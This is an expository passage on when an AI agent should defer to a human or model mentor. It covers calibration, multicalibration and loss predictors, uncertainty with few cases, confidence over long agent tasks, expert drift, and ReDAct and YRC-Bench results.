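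Such data exist when several experts can label the same image, or when a small model learns from a large one that can answer the same question repeatedly. They generally don't exist for health outcomes, which, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, happen only once per patient. A hospital can sometimes compare patients with identical records instead, as Alur and colleagues did in the emergency departments, but the more detailed the records, the fewer identical pairs it will find.

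The source of repeated labels also matters, because two doctors trained in the same way may make the same mistake about a scan, and the method would then count the scan as clear. Even a perfect estimate of the split would not account for the bedside mentor's sign, which isn't in the record.

### Calibration on average

Designers can check expected losses more easily. An agent is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of reacting do react. The average loss from treating those patients is 0.30, as the agent expects. To check this, the hospital needs only one outcome per patient.

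A calibrated agent can still misjudge the risk for some groups of patients, because calibration concerns averages. Suppose the agent predicts a 30% chance of a reaction for each of 1,000 patients. The 900 patients with familiar records react 27% of the time, and the 100 with unfamiliar records react 57% of the time. That makes 243 + 57 = 300 reactions, so the agent is perfectly calibrated. Yet treating a patient with an unfamiliar record has an expected loss of 0.57, so the agent would do better to withhold treatment, which has an expected loss of 0.40.

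The designer could try to train a second program to predict where the agent will do badly. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies what such a program, called a *loss predictor*, can achieve. It compares the loss predictor with the agent's *self-estimate*, the loss that the agent's own probability implies. Under squared error, a prediction of 30% implies an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the example, a loss predictor that could recognise the unfamiliar records would estimate a loss of 0.318 for them and 0.198 for the familiar ones.

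Any such improvement reveals a fault in the agent's probabilities. An agent is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated within every subgroup that a chosen class of tests can pick out, as well as overall. Let p(x) be its prediction for input x, Y the outcome (0 or 1), and c a function that gives more or less weight to different inputs. The multicalibration error is the largest value of

|E[(Y − p(x)) · c(x)]|

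over all the functions c in the class. Gollakota and colleagues define a loss predictor's *advantage* as the amount by which its mean squared error in estimating the loss is lower than that of the agent's self-estimate. They prove that

½ × (largest advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage),

where the functions c are built from the loss predictors, and the advantage on the right is over a slightly larger set of them. So predicting an agent's losses better than it does itself is about as hard as finding a subgroup for which its probabilities are wrong. Once designers have found such a subgroup, they can use it to correct the agent.

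They tested this on two public datasets, one on credit default and one on bank marketing, with six types of predictor and four types of loss predictor. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the original predictor was worse calibrated in its worst subgroup. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were already well calibrated, and a neural network trained to predict their losses had almost no advantage, even within subgroups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theory to classifiers that abstain, whose ability to forecast their own mistakes determines how well they can rank cases for abstention.

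But a loss predictor that has information the agent lacks may have an advantage no matter how good the agent is. Gollakota and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. The hospital also has its doctors' observations and the patients' histories, which it may be able to use to predict or correct the model's errors.

An agent can also make a serious mistake while estimating its own loss accurately. Under squared error, a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so the agent's estimate of that loss is always right, even if the prediction is useless. Withholding treatment likewise has a fixed loss of 0.40. An agent that puts a patient's risk at 50% withholds the drug and knows its loss exactly. If the drug is safe for that kind of patient, deferring to a mentor who knows this would reduce the loss by 0.40. The agent can detect that gain only by estimating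 the mentor's loss.

### When there are few cases to check

Multicalibration requires outcomes from every subgroup it is supposed to cover, and a new kind of record may have none. The main objection to skipping the split is that the rule comparing expected losses treats the 0.30 in case A and the 0.30 in case B alike, although thousands of outcomes support one and only a guess supports the other. A defender of the split can accept that the comparison is right in principle and still want a warning when the estimates are unreliable.

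Suppose the agent has seen ten patients with a certain record, three of whom reacted. The 95% confidence interval for the reaction rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Treating is the better choice only if the rate is below 40%, so the agent could easily be wrong to treat. With 900 reactions among 3,000 patients, the interval is about 28% to 32%, so the agent can be confident that treating is better.

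A Bayesian agent takes this into account, but the result depends on its starting beliefs. If the agent began by considering every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, it now expects a rate of about 33%. It would treat the next patient, and it would value the rate mentor's information at only 0.028, less than the fee of 0.05. If it began with case B's belief that the rate is either 0 or 60%, a single reaction proves that the rate is 60%. It would withhold treatment and put no value on asking. The same ten patients therefore lead the two agents to opposite choices, and neither agent's calculation shows how much its choice depends on its starting beliefs. With 3,000 patients, almost any starting belief that allows for a rate near 30% leads to the same choice.

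So the objection seems right, and an agent does need to know how much evidence supports its loss estimate. But the epistemic score from the split doesn't reliably measure this. The same model computes the score and the loss estimate, so wrong assumptions affect both. The agent with the beliefs of case B would report no epistemic uncertainty after the first reaction. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider it misleading to claim that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs far from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty doesn't.

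Counting the known outcomes from similar cases, or measuring how unusual the input is, would give a more direct warning. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of how common an input is among unfamiliar cases to how common it is in the training data. That ratio doesn't involve losses or outcomes, so it differs from regret. Deciding which cases count as similar is also difficult, because it is another modelling choice.

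A warning of this kind shows that the estimate of the agent's loss is weak. It does not establish that the agent should defer, because the mentor may have seen as few of these patients as the agent has.

### Confidence over a long task

Language-model agents that work through many steps are harder to calibrate. Lin and colleagues measured how well calibrated four of them were in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence was not consistently better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all points in a run also hid the fact that the agents became overconfident late in their tasks.

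Lin and colleagues prove that calibrating each step doesn't solve this, because the errors at different steps are related. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and the task fails if any step does. If the errors are independent, the agent completes 35% of its tasks. If all ten steps fail together or not at all, it completes 90%. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it completes none. A stated confidence of 90% at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

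To estimate the loss from continuing, an agent needs to record how whole runs end. Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts doesn't remove this need, because a score for a single step, even an epistemic one, doesn't show how errors combine over a run.

### The mentor's record

To make the comparison, the agent also has to learn the mentor's loss from the mentor's past decisions. Its estimate needn't be very precise. Suppose the bedside mentor misses the sign in a share m of the patients who have it, and never sees it in anyone else. In case A, the gain from deferring falls from 0.18 to 0.18 × (1 − m), which exceeds the fee of 0.05 as long as m is below 72%, so the agent can be quite wrong about m and still defer correctly.

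Estimating the gain also needn't take many patients. If the hospital passed a random half of the patients like the one in case A to the mentor, about 60 patients in each half would be enough to put the expected gain of 0.18 two standard errors above the fee. But if no two patients had the same record, the hospital couldn't estimate the split, however many patients it had.

The estimate may not stay correct, however. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine CIFAR-10H labellers who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of their session.

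They trained a classifier to defer when the expert was more likely to be right than it was. One version assumed that the expert's accuracy was constant, and others let it change over a sequence of 50 images. The table shows how often the combined system was right with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real labellers. The adaptive version in the table also received feedback on the expert's earlier answers.

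| Labeller | Constant accuracy | Changing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the labellers' real answers, but there were only 200 answers per labeller, so the gain for labeller 54 could have been due to chance. Adapting to the time of day also improved the detection of findings in chest X-rays in a simulation of radiologists tiring over a working week. The researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of what would happen in real hospitals.

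Most of the benefit came from knowing when the expert tends to tire. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped in a way that hadn't occurred in training.

An agent gets such feedback only on cases it defers. If it decides that the mentor is too tired to be worth the fee, it stops deferring and can't find out that the mentor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to check. A check wouldn't be worth the fee for that case alone, but it could be over the whole series of cases, as were questions whose answers help with later patients.

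### Trials without the split

The rule used by Mou and colleagues contains no aleatoric or epistemic term. Neither does *ReDAct*, which lets a small language model hand single steps of a task to a large one. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested *ReDAct* in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and in MiniGrid, where an agent has to find a key and open a door.

The small model reasons about the situation, then chooses an action. The system scores the model's uncertainty about the action from the probabilities it gave to each *token* (a word or piece of a word). *Sequence probability* adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities, *perplexity* averages them, and *mean token entropy* averages the entropy at each token. All three measure total uncertainty. If the score is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and takes the step instead. Piatrashyn and colleagues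 set the threshold so that the large model would step in about five times per task.

The choice of where to measure uncertainty was based on 2,411 steps that another model had judged correct or incorrect. Uncertainty scores for the chosen action were higher for an incorrect step than for a correct one 68 to 71% of the time, compared with 60 to 68% for scores for the reasoning. These signals are far from precise but were good enough to be useful. The table gives the results for 400 household tasks with Qwen3-80B as the small model and Qwen3-480B as the large one.

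| Who acts | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Small model, deferring at random | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Small model, deferring on perplexity | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Large model only | 79.3% | $52.44 |

Deferring about 15% of steps was thus nearly as good as using the large model throughout, at less than a third of the cost. But random deferral achieved most of the improvement, and perplexity-based deferral beat it by three points, which is about the size of the statistical error. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-based deferral beat random deferral for every combination of models, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance. In MiniGrid, with GPT-5.2 as the large model, perplexity-based deferral reached 95%, compared with 93% for random deferral and 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

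The mentor in these trials had no observations that the agent lacked, but it was a stronger model, so it was likely to help with most of the steps the agent found difficult. When that is true, a threshold on the agent's own uncertainty can work without any estimate of the mentor's loss. It wasn't true in the intervention study by Vasudev and colleagues, where the same agent carried on after each warning and accurate predictions of failure did harm. Piatrashyn and colleagues didn't compare an epistemic score with a total one, or either with a rule trained on the gain, so their results don't show which is best. The experiments with the labellers, who saw the same images as the classifier, don't show this either.

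The agent may also have no record of its mentor to learn from. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) presents YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this problem with simulated experts in a variety of environments. The agent never interacts with an expert during training. At test time it faces conditions it hasn't seen, and must decide when to act and when to hand over control. It can estimate its own loss from its training, though unfamiliar conditions make that estimate doubtful. It has no data on the expert's loss, so its designer has to assume a value, as Chow's rule does.
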